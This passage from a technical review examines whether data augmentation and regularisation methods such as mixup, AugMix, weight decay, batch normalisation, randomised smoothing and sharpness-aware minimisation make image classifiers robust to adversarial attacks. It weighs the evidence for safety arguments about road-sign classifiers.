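The oldest practices did best in the tests by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues. A random mixture of rotations, flips and colour changes greatly improved both clean and robust accuracy. Every newer method was also more robust when combined with this mixture than when used alone.

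The budgets were tiny, though. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by one brightness level, an eighth of the usual allowance on CIFAR-10. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose budgets just large enough to show differences between the networks, and even at these budgets the error rates in their CIFAR-10 plots start at roughly 50%. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but the results do not show protection against the attacks people usually worry about.

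The 2020 experiments used larger budgets, and the differences between the kinds of augmentation shrank as the attack became stronger. With 100 steps and an ℓ2 budget, errors under attack rose as the share of flipped, cropped and recoloured images increased, but with an ℓ∞ budget they fell, so the same augmentation can look helpful or harmful depending on the norm.

### Random erasing

Random erasing, the method that had seemed most relevant to stickers, left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.80%, which is practically no protection. On SVHN, it raised robust accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. But Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that Cutout slightly reduced robust accuracy when they used it alone.

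These attacks make small changes across the whole picture, so the results do not directly test whether erasing protects against a patch. They do show that training a network to cope with a missing region gives it little resistance to these small changes.

### Mixup and CutMix

The results for mixup seem to conflict. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured a gain of nearly 6 points, while Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that mixup alone greatly reduced robust accuracy.

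The attack budgets may explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues' baseline network classified only 0.43% of images correctly under attack, so mixup could not have made it noticeably worse. A network attacked with a budget of 1/255 still classifies some images correctly, so its accuracy can drop further. The harm therefore appears with small attacks, against which mixup should, in theory, be most likely to help. This does not refute the theory, which does not guarantee an improvement over ordinary training, but it is a good reason not to rely on the theory when choosing a training method.

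Gradient masking might make the harm look larger than it is. Blended labels tend to keep a network's scores small, so mixup networks may simply be easier to attack with PGD. A test without gradients is needed to show whether this fully explains the apparent harm.

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* reports a test that does not rely on gradients. The researchers tried 1,000 random perturbations of a fixed size on each image and counted how often the predicted class changed. Networks trained with a large share of mixup images changed their predictions more often than the others. Masked gradients cannot cause this, so at least part of the apparent harm from mixup is probably real.

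In the 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10, only about 0.3% to 1% of random changes altered a network's prediction, while a deliberate attack of the same size produced error rates of roughly 50% or more.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also looked for a cause in the augmented images, comparing them with two sets of images that Ilyas and colleagues had built, one from robust features and one from non-robust features. Images made by mixup and CutMix were closest to the non-robust set, while flipped, rotated and recoloured images were farthest from it. This fits the idea that blending images encourages a network to use fragile patterns, but a correlation across a handful of methods cannot establish the cause.

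The results for combined augmentations help explain why mixup got a better reputation. When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues added mixup to flips, rotations and colour changes, robust accuracy was slightly higher than without any augmentation, but those three alone gave a larger gain. Researchers who compared only the full combination with no augmentation could have credited mixup with the gain, even though mixup had made it smaller.

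Results also depend on the images. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that mixup gave higher robust accuracy than AugMix, at 6.22% against 3.32%. On SVHN, mixup reduced robust accuracy from 9.78% to 1.36%, while AugMix raised it to 17.19%. SVHN's house numbers probably resemble road signs more than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles do, so a developer who chose mixup for a sign classifier because of its CIFAR-10 result might have picked the less robust method.

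### The effect of soft labels

Mixup changes both the images and their labels, and Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. A soft label assigns most of the probability to the correct class and spreads the rest over the others, whereas a normal label assigns all of it to one class.

Without soft labels, mixup left 3.91% robust accuracy under FGSM, slightly less than the 4.60% of the baseline. With soft labels it left 21.14%. Soft labels also raised the baseline to 16.67% without any augmentation. The blended pictures therefore contributed little of mixup's apparent gain. (The paper lists identical figures with soft labels for mixup and CutMix, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.)

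Soft labels had an even larger effect on most of the other methods, though not on CutMix. Under FGSM, they raised accuracy from 6.37% to 43.48% with RandAugment and from 3.75% to 44.15% with AugMix. Much of this gain disappeared under PGD, where RandAugment with soft labels kept 22.11% accuracy. The best combination of ordinary methods, random erasing with AugMix and soft labels, kept 33.58%.

The robust accuracy of 33.58% from ordinary training is the most favourable result for augmentation in any of these studies. If confirmed, it would strongly support the middle claim, but it needs a better test. Soft labels may have weakened the attack by changing the size of the network's scores, and ten-step PGD gave implausibly high results elsewhere in the same paper. Evaluating the same network with AutoAttack would take little compute and could resolve much of the doubt.

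Wang and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that robustness comes from combining diverse augmentations with soft labels rather than from any single technique. Their new method, combined with random erasing and AugMix, reached 48.83% under PGD. The method trains a separate network to produce perturbations that fool classifiers, then adds them to the training images. Because it is designed to protect against adversarial inputs, the result provides little evidence about augmentation that developers adopt for other reasons.

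### AugMix and corruption

AugMix is the clearest example of a method that works well for its intended purpose but poorly against attack. In Yoo and Yoon's experiments, it cut the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 30.54% to 15.24%. This result could reasonably be used in a safety argument as evidence of better performance in fog or snow. But the same kind of network had only 0.43% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

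PixMix, a related method that mixes other pictures into the training image, reduced the corruption error further, to 10.57%. Its robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was 0.54%. Both methods did slightly worse under this attack than the baseline without augmentation, which had 1.52%.

The ℓ2 results are better. AugMix raised robust accuracy by 7 points, although part of this gain came from clean accuracy rising from 90.25% to 95.60%. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, about 25% were still classified correctly afterwards without AugMix and 31% with it.

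This gain did not extend to all datasets. AugMix raised robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 1.28% to 7.22% on CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 42.11% to 38.88% on a reduced version of ImageNet. On full ImageNet, robust accuracy changed by only 0.1 points in a single run.

The results also do not fully fit Yoo and Yoon's explanation that an augmentation helps if it produces many images close to the original. On CIFAR-100, about 10% of AugMix images lay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the original, compared with 0.12% of PixMix images. Yet PixMix gave higher robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 (9.89%, compared with 7.22% for AugMix). Nearby images may help, but some other factor must also affect robustness.

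Wang and colleagues cite Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues as showing that AugMix can harm robustness when used alone, but that study did not test AugMix. A safety argument should not repeat the attribution. The evidence that AugMix may cause harm comes from the ℓ∞ and reduced ImageNet results, and it is weaker than the evidence against mixup.

### When the attacker uses the same changes

All the attacks discussed so far alter pixels in ways that no augmentation was designed to imitate. Engstrom and colleagues ran a fairer test of augmentation. Their attacker could only rotate a picture by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, and they trained networks on random rotations and shifts from the same range.

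The attacker tried all 775 combinations of 31 rotation angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions, and succeeded if any of them caused an error. The attacker only needs to submit pictures and see the network's answers, and does not need to know its weights. The attack reduced the accuracy of standard networks from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

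Random augmentation, with changes drawn from the same range the attacker could use, largely removed the vulnerability on MNIST but helped only marginally on the other two datasets. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack by 3 points, to 34%.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier misclassifies each picture at only 8 of the 775 combinations of rotation and shift. A tester who picks combinations at random will measure about 99% accuracy, but an attacker who tries every combination will reduce accuracy to zero. Random augmentation has the same weakness as the random test, because the network already classifies about 99 of every 100 training copies correctly.

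Engstrom and colleagues therefore tried a method called worst-of-10. For each training image, it makes ten randomly rotated and shifted copies, runs the network on all of them and trains on the one with the highest loss. In the invented example, this would find one of the eight errors about 10% of the time instead of 1%. It makes training about six times slower. The method is a rough form of adversarial training, so it is meant to protect against adversarial inputs.

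The experiments also tested voting, in which the system classifies several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each picture and returns the most common answer. This relies on the network being much more accurate on random rotations and shifts than on worst-case ones. Voting requires no change to training, but the copies may be rotated or shifted further than the pictures the network was trained on. For example, if an attacker rotates a picture by 30° and the system adds up to another 15°, the network may have to classify a picture turned by 45°.

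Choosing the worst of a few changes and voting at run time let the paper's best ImageNet model keep 56% accuracy under the strongest attack, 22 points more than the network with random augmentation. These methods gave several times the benefit of random changes alone. Random augmentation did help, which supports the weak claim, but the comparison counts heavily against the strong one.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) describes regularised training that, in tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, reduced errors under rotation and translation attacks by about 20% compared with earlier augmentation-based methods, including adversarial training. The reduction is relative, so an error rate of 30% would fall to about 24%.

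Engstrom and colleagues also found that resistance to small pixel changes did not imply resistance to rotations, and that combining the two attacks reduced accuracy further. A developer who needs both protections has to train and test for both. The tests also need different tools, because gradient attacks often missed errors that the grid search found. The loss has many separate peaks as the picture turns and shifts, so PGD, the usual attack on pixels, could make a classifier look much more resistant to rotation than it is.

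### Noise in training and votes at run time

Training on Gaussian noise gave Ford and colleagues only a moderate gain against attack. Noise can also give a mathematical guarantee, but this requires a vote over noisy copies whenever the system classifies a picture. The technique is called randomised smoothing, and in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019 it works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a noise level σ and trains a network on images with Gaussian noise of that size.
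2. At run time, the system makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh noise to each and classifies them all.
3. It returns the class with the most votes.
4. To certify the answer, it uses the votes to calculate a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class. If p is more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the answer of an ideal vote with unlimited copies.

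The radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The system can obtain a slightly larger radius by also calculating an upper limit on the probability of the second most common class. The simpler formula assumes that all the remaining votes could go to one other class.

The guarantee rests on how much two clouds of noise overlap. When an attacker moves the picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Some copies now fall where the network gives a different answer, but the two clouds still overlap. The greatest loss of votes occurs when the boundary between the two answers is flat and δ points straight at it. The winning class then still receives at least a share

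$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes, which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels at least 90% of noisy copies of a stop sign image as "stop". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. After any change to the image with an ℓ2 norm below 0.32, the classifier will still label most noisy copies as "stop", whichever attack produced the change.

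The formula gives the same number as the earlier estimate of the distance from an image to the nearest error, with μ equal to 1 − p. This number is only an estimate for a single run of the network, because it assumes a nearly flat boundary, but for the vote it is a guaranteed minimum whatever the shape of the network's boundary.

The guarantee is modest under an ℓ∞ budget. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.5/255 gives a change of length at most about 0.33, slightly more than a radius of 0.32 covers. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a length of 1.74. To certify a radius that large with σ at 0.25, the classifier would have to label all but about two in a trillion noisy copies correctly. With σ at 1, it would have to label only 96% correctly, but noise that strong would obscure most of the picture.

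The number of votes also limits the certificate. If all 1,000 copies get the same class, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to 0.95. A hundred times more computation increases the radius by only about half, which could be a problem for a car that has to recognise a sign quickly.

The proof for voting holds for any base network, even one trained without noise. But an ordinary network may misclassify so many noisy copies that the right class loses the vote or wins with only a tiny guaranteed radius. Training on noise raises the share of correct votes, which makes the guarantee useful.

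A network trained on noise but run only once per image has no guarantee of resisting adversarial inputs, because an attacker needs just one nearby image that it misclassifies. Running the network on many noisy copies of the image and taking a vote limits the influence of these rare errors, because each copy is only one vote.

In an assurance argument, the developer can count noise augmentation as a training-time method but must count voting as part of the deployed system. If an engineer removes the vote to save computing time, the certificate no longer applies, even though the training and weights are unchanged. The certificate also covers only small ℓ2 changes, which excludes large stickers and most rotations.

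### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Developers can also use augmentation alongside adversarial training. Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Because augmentation reduces ordinary overfitting, researchers expected it to reduce robust overfitting too.

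At first, several groups, including Rice and colleagues (2020), found that data augmentation did not improve robustness to adversarial inputs, as Rebuffi and colleagues recount in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021). Rebuffi and colleagues then found that the augmentation methods Cutout, CutMix and mixup could all improve robustness when combined with weight averaging, which uses an average of the network's weights from different points in training.

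A developer using adversarial training cannot assume that a given augmentation will add robustness. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues summarise a companion paper by Rebuffi and colleagues, also on adversarial training, in which Cutout and images from a generative model helped, CutMix made no difference and mixup reduced robustness.

Later researchers found that weight averaging was not essential. *Data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training* attributes success to the diversity and hardness of the augmentation. More diverse augmentation can improve both clean and robust accuracy, while harder augmentation can, within a certain limit, raise robust accuracy but reduce clean accuracy. In *AROID*, Li, Qiu and Spratling (2024) had the system learn during training which augmentation to apply to each image.

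Adversarial training makes a network resist attacks on its training images, and augmentation helps that resistance carry over to new images. Standard training provides little resistance to carry over, so these results do not mean that the same augmentation would protect a network trained that way. A developer could cite this work to justify including augmentation in adversarial training, but not to justify skipping adversarial training.

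Augmentation may improve robustness more when some classes have few images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long Tailed Distributions* (2024) reports that augmentation significantly improved robustness on such data, in contrast to results on balanced data, and attributes the improvement to greater diversity. This could matter for road signs, since developers usually have many more pictures of speed limit signs than of rare warning signs.

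Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, combined adversarial training with data augmentation on hyperspectral remote-sensing images, which differ greatly from photographs because they record hundreds of narrow bands of light. With adversarial training alone, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.85% on one dataset but 27.52% on another, and many of the errors were predictions of a single dominant class. The researchers added a form of RandAugment to vary the training spectra and reduce this concentration of errors. They report that their methods are competitive with the best existing defences for such images.

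## Experiments on regularisation and normalisation

Regularisation changes how a network learns from its training images without changing the images. Under attack, the results range from clear harm with batch normalisation to a real gain with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to stay accurate when its weights change slightly. This gain is large only when the attack changes the image very slightly, and adversarial training gives a much larger one.

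### Weight decay

Weight decay cannot protect a linear classifier just by shrinking all its weights together, so any protection has to come from an indirect effect. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, explain this effect by writing the score as ‖w‖₂ times d(x), the signed distance from the image to the boundary. With the logistic loss, training then minimises

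$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_2\,y\,d(x)}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_2 .$$

The size of the weights determines how quickly the loss fades with distance from the boundary. Suppose two correctly classified images lie 0.1 and 1 away from it. If ‖w‖₂ is 10, moving the boundary away from the nearer image lowers the loss about 5,900 times as fast as moving it away from the farther one. If ‖w‖₂ is 1, the ratio is only 1.8. With large weights, a few images near the boundary determine its position, whereas with small weights all the images influence it and it ends up roughly midway between the average images of the two classes. Adversarial training instead subtracts ε from every y d(x) and leaves the scale unchanged.

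Galloway, Tanay and Taylor tested weight penalties and adversarial training on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, using FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. FGSM is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear model, so gradient masking is not a concern. An earlier classifier without weight decay had an error rate of 99% under this attack. Strong weight decay reduced it to 64%, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, reduced it to 43%. The second penalty is expected to do better because ‖w‖₁ determines the ℓ∞ margin. In exchange, clean error rose from 1.6% to about 4%. Adversarial training had a similar clean error and only about 29% error under attack, but its classifier failed when an attacker changed a small number of pixels completely. A classifier with weight decay coped reasonably well with both attacks.

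The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer network with and without weight decay and attacked both with 20 steps of PGD. For budgets below 16/255, weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, and by at most 6.8, at 5/255. Beyond 16/255, where accuracy had fallen to around 15%, the network without weight decay did better. Weight decay keeps scores small, which tends to make cross-entropy attacks easier, so the gain at small budgets probably did not come from masked gradients.

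This is fair support for the weak claim, but Galloway and colleagues also call weight decay sounder than adversarial training. Their small networks outperformed the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues only when an attacker could shift every pixel value by more than 40/255, or about 16% of its range. At the usual limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained network did better.

The strength of weight decay also affects robustness in adversarial training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compares several strengths on a large network trained on CIFAR-10. A weight decay of 0.0005 gave better robust accuracy than 0.0001 or 0.0002, although the networks could reach the same clean accuracy. A developer who chooses the strength by clean accuracy alone could therefore pick a less robust network.

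### Label smoothing

In a ReLU network without constant terms, weight decay also shrinks the scores. Reducing the weights in each of four layers by 10% makes every score 34% smaller. Label smoothing limits the scores more directly by changing the labels. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the new label is

$$\tilde y=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the right class gets a target probability of 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01. The loss is lowest when the right class's score exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5.

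A gap of 4.5 says little about the margin, which also depends on how fast the gap shrinks when the pixels change. But label smoothing can easily mislead a simple attack. If the network matches its targets exactly, the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=0.01\sum_{k\ \text{wrong}}\nabla_x z_k-0.09\,\nabla_x z_{\text{right}} .$$

An attack that follows this gradient tries to raise all nine wrong scores at once, although raising one far enough would cause an error. A single step may therefore miss a misclassified point close to the original input. Taking more steps reduces this problem because one wrong class comes to dominate the gradient, and a targeted attack avoids it by aiming at one class from the start.

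This could explain why the apparent robust accuracy of RandAugment with soft labels fell by about half when Wang and colleagues replaced FGSM with ten steps of PGD. A targeted attack might remove much of the rest, so the accuracy left under PGD is too uncertain to support even partial credit in a safety argument.

### Dropout

Dropout sets each of a layer's values to zero with probability q at every training step and divides the surviving values by 1 − q to keep the average the same. For a linear model with a squared-error loss, averaging over the random choices gives

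$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \frac{m_i}{1-q}\,w_i x_i-y\Big)^2\Big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2,$$

where mᵢ is 0 for a dropped input and 1 otherwise. The extra term is smallest, for a given score, when every input contributes the same amount, so dropout spreads the model's reliance evenly.

Spreading reliance evenly across inputs can make an attack easier, though. For example, a model might have one strong input, which equals the class (+1 or −1), and four weak inputs, each equal to 0.1 times the class. All the classifiers below give class +1 a score of 1.

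| Classifier | Weight on the strong input | Weight on each weak input | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smallest weight-decay penalty | 0.96 | 0.096 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| Smallest dropout penalty | 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The dropout solution gives each weak input ten times the weight of the strong one so that they contribute equally, which lets an attacker change the score a lot by shifting the weak inputs slightly. Weight decay instead gives the weak inputs small weights. The example is artificial, and in a real network dropout usually acts on hidden neurons while the attacker changes pixels, but it shows that a model can rely on many inputs and still be easy to attack.

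Experiments that combine dropout with other methods can't show whether dropout itself protects a classifier against adversarial inputs. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor complain that earlier work often used a small weight penalty together with regularisers such as dropout, which behave differently, so it is hard to tell which caused an effect. A developer who wants to claim that dropout provides this protection needs a comparison that changes only dropout and uses an attack at least as strong as AutoAttack.

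### Early stopping

Early stopping might help protect a network against attack because long training can push it towards the fragile solutions that Vardi and colleagues describe. But the usual stopping rule uses only the error on clean held-out images, and a network can have a low error on clean images and still have no resistance to attack.

An extreme case comes from adversarial training with single-step attacks, which developers use because it takes relatively little compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a Wide ResNet trained on FGSM examples of CIFAR-10 images. At a budget of 4/255, the network had 87.86% clean accuracy and 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, it still had 84.89% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% in all three runs, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. A stopping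 rule based on clean accuracy would have accepted the network, and one based on FGSM accuracy could easily have done so too, since the network had trained on that attack.

Robust overfitting develops more slowly and also affects adversarial training with many-step attacks. Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that stopping training when robust accuracy on new images was near its peak could match the gains from most of the more complicated improvements proposed for adversarial training. A developer has to attack held-out images throughout training to find that peak.

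Early stopping doesn't replace the right amount of weight decay. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that networks with the two weaker weight decay settings overfitted sooner, so it also tried lowering their learning rate just before overfitting began, at epochs 40 and 45 instead of 100 and 105. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with stronger weight decay but were still less robust.

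These results all concern resistance that adversarial training has already produced. Early stopping can preserve that resistance, but this is no evidence that stopping an ordinary training run early would create any.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation probably makes networks easier to attack, although the survey by Ashmore and colleagues seemed to credit it with protection. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) argue in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that rescaling each internal value by the mean and standard deviation of its batch discards information about how far apart images are. Clear and ambiguous images can end up with similar internal values, although a good classifier should give the clear ones a larger margin. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify an attack. If a hidden value has a standard deviation of 0.01, normalisation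 magnifies any change the attacker causes in it a hundredfold.

Researchers trained networks with and without batch normalisation and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The networks included VGGs, which are plain stacks of layers, and a Wide ResNet. The Wide ResNet without batch normalisation used Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights that makes such a network trainable. For ImageNet, the researchers used ready-made networks and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five.

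| Images and network | Clean accuracy, without → with | In Gaussian noise | Under PGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.60% → 94.46% | 83.6% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 79% → 73% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 69% → 58% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 90.38% → 91.52% | 60.67% → 65.36% | 32.81% → 21.96% |

In every row, batch normalisation improved clean accuracy but reduced accuracy under attack. A developer who compared only clean accuracy would therefore always use batch normalisation.

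The perturbation budget was 0.03, or 0.01 for ImageNet. Galloway and colleagues first rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of 1, so the budget is probably in standard deviations rather than on the usual scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, 0.03 standard deviations is only about 2/255 on the usual scale, which would explain how an ordinary network kept 52.9% accuracy.

They also ran an ℓ2 attack with a budget large enough to include every change the ℓ∞ attacker could make, so accuracy should have been at least as low as under the ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-10, VGG8 instead kept 65.6% accuracy without batch normalisation and 59.7% with it, compared with 52.9% and 35.7% under ℓ∞. The ℓ2 attack must have missed many errors, so the 6-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the harm from batch normalisation.

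The main finding still looks sound. Galloway and colleagues say they did not intend a formal security evaluation, but a stronger attack could only lower the figures for batch normalisation further. The finding would be wrong only if gradient masking made the networks without batch normalisation look more robust than they are. The noise results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 make this less likely, because adding random noise requires no gradients. On ImageNet, the noise results were mixed, but attacks transferred from other networks gave results that agreed with those of the direct attacks.

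*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) also supports the finding but proposes a different cause. A finished network usually classifies one image at a time, so it uses averages of the mean and standard deviation stored during training. The paper points out that these averages are right only if new images come from the same distribution as the training images, and an attack deliberately shifts them away from it. If the stored averages are to blame, a developer might repair a trained network by changing how it normalises new images, but this would not restore information lost during training, the other proposed cause.

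The evidence suggests that batch normalisation is not the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. Among the ready-made ImageNet networks, DenseNet121 with batch normalisation kept 34.75% accuracy under PGD, while VGG-13 without it kept 29.16%. Depth also mattered. In a longer CIFAR-10 experiment, the shallower VGG8 with batch normalisation was about as robust (40.6%) as VGG13 without it (40.3%). Adversarial training also works on common networks that contain batch normalisation, such as PreActResNet-18, and makes them much more robust.

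Averaged over 19 types of corruption on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised the error by about 2 points, mostly because of noise. But it improved the Wide ResNet's accuracy by 2.8 points in snow and 4.9 points at altered contrast, so removing it could hurt in bad weather. A developer of a road-sign classifier might reasonably keep it for those gains, as long as they don't claim in the safety argument that it has no effect on robustness to adversarial inputs.

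### Penalties on input gradients

A penalty on input gradients has the most direct connection to attacks of any method in this section. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately L(x) + δ·∇ₓL. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε can therefore raise it by about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \delta\cdot\nabla_x L=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2 ,$$

and the penalty λ‖∇ₓL‖₂² makes this quantity small at every training image. With an ℓ∞ budget, the increase is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. For very small budgets, the penalty does nearly the same job as adversarial training with a single step.

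Drucker and LeCun proposed this penalty in the early 1990s, before research on adversarial examples in deep networks, to help networks generalise to new inputs. They called it double backpropagation because it uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, twice, first to find how the loss changes with the pixels and then to find how that gradient changes with the weights.

Ross and Doshi-Velez later used the penalty as a defence against attacks. They found that networks trained with it resisted adversarial examples built to fool other networks. This is encouraging, but the test is weak because the attacker doesn't use the gradients of the network under attack. They also found that examples built to fool the penalised networks fooled the others, which shows that the penalised networks still had adversarial examples close to ordinary inputs.

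A stronger test is important here because training can reduce the penalty by enlarging the scores, without moving the decision boundary. If the right score leads by 2 in a classifier with two classes, doubling both scores shrinks the gradient of the loss by a factor of 3.3 and the penalty by a factor of 11, while the image stays the same distance from the boundary. A small gradient can therefore come from a smoother network or a more confident one, and an attack that uses the cross-entropy loss may not distinguish the two. The penalty also covers only the gradient at the training image, and the gradient may be much larger a short distance away. An attack with many steps and a loss that ignores the scale of the scores would address both problems.

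This penalty is a defence if the developer chooses its weight λ to resist attacks, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did, and it then needs the same adaptive testing as any other defence. If the developer instead chooses λ to improve accuracy on ordinary held-back images, as Drucker and LeCun's purpose would suggest, the penalty is general regularisation and any resistance to attack is incidental.

In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) used a version of the penalty as general regularisation and chose its strength on clean validation images. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 89.30% to 92.03% and accuracy on corrupted images from 73.36% to 81.39%. This is a good reason to use the penalty for a classifier that must work in poor conditions. They did not test this version under attack, so the paper has no figure for its effect on adversarial inputs.

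### TASER

Kozyra and Reinert did attack networks trained with their own regulariser, TASER, which extends the gradient penalty with information about what typical images look like. They penalise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(\Delta f(x)+\nabla\log p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here f is a single number that summarises the network's output, such as the gap between the scores, and Δf is the sum of its second derivatives, a measure of curvature. The vector ∇log p(x), which a separate model estimates, points in the direction in which images become more typical fastest. The second term is large if the network's output changes a lot along that direction. The penalty therefore concentrates on changes that make an image look more or less natural, whereas an ordinary gradient penalty treats all directions alike.

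TASER is meant to handle changes in the data, such as noise and different instruments, and Kozyra and Reinert treat attacks as a supplementary test. Added to standard training without augmentation, it raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.0% to 10.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. But it also lowered clean accuracy by 7 points, and PGD adversarial training without TASER reached 17.8% under the same conditions.

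They also added TASER to five kinds of adversarial training, again without augmentation, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.6 to 9.9 points. They then repeated the experiment with different amounts of augmentation for one of the five, TRADES, which trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for attacked copies.

| Augmentation | AutoAttack, without → with TASER | Clean accuracy, without → with TASER |
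|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% → 29.4% | 67.2% → 65.9% |
| Horizontal flips | 28.7% → 30.0% | 72.3% → 65.4% |
| Flips and random crops | 34.4% → 25.7% | 74.1% → 61.9% |

TASER produced a gain of 7.4 points without augmentation but a loss of 8.7 points with the full set of augmentations. Flips and crops alone raised the baseline by 12.4 points, so a developer would do better to use them without TASER. TASER's gain of 1.3 points with flips may be due to chance, because two separate TRADES runs without augmentation or TASER differed by about 3 points (18.9% and 22.0%).

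Augmentation and TASER each improved TRADES on their own, but together they did worse than augmentation alone, so gains from separate experiments can't be assumed to add up. Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the model of typical images did not match the flipped and cropped ones, but they did not test this explanation separately. If they are right, a better-matched model might restore some of the gain.

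### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, has the best evidence of incidental robustness among these methods. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst small change to them:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\rho}L(w+\Delta,x,y).$$

At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This takes two gradients per step instead of one. Developers use SAM because it tends to improve accuracy on new images.

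Sharpness-aware minimisation uses the same formula as adversarial training, except that it changes the weights instead of the image. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate the connection with a layer that computes Wx. Changing the weights by Δ gives Wx + Δx, and changing the input by δ gives Wx + Wδ. Both add something to the layer's output, so later layers that learn to tolerate the first may also tolerate the second. According to Yoo and Yoon, weights that tolerate changes up to size ρ also protect against small input changes. The size of the protected region depends on how sensitive the network is to its pixels compared with its weights, so a network that is much more sensitive to its pixels would need a large ρ to gain much.

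Wei and colleagues also analyse synthetic data with one strong feature and d weak ones, similar to the data used by Tsipras and colleagues. They show that SAM gives more weight to the strong feature than ordinary training does, and estimate the increase as ⅔w*ρ², where w* is the weight under ordinary training. This estimate seems far too high, because their proof replaces a factor of exp(−w²/2d) with exp(−w²). With the original factor, the increase is w*ρ²/(3d), which is 2d times smaller, or 2,000 times smaller with 1,000 weak features. SAM still shifts weight towards the strong feature, but the theory no longer explains an effect large enough to measure.

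The experiments are more convincing. Wei and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each method and attacked it with ten steps of PGD. The table gives their results for SAM at the largest ρ they tried, 0.4, and for the best of their eight adversarially trained networks at each budget. The last column gives SAM's improvement over standard training as a share of adversarial training's improvement.

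| Budget | Standard | SAM | Best adversarial training | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 16/255 | 76.1% | 84.0% | 91.0% | 53% |
| ℓ2, 32/255 | 51.7% | 64.4% | 87.5% | 35% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 39.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% | 35% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 8.9% | 15.6% | 81.3% | 9% |

SAM helped at every budget, but it closed a smaller share of the gap as the budget grew. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it closed about a third of the gap at 1/255 and less than a tenth at 2/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, little of the gain would probably remain.

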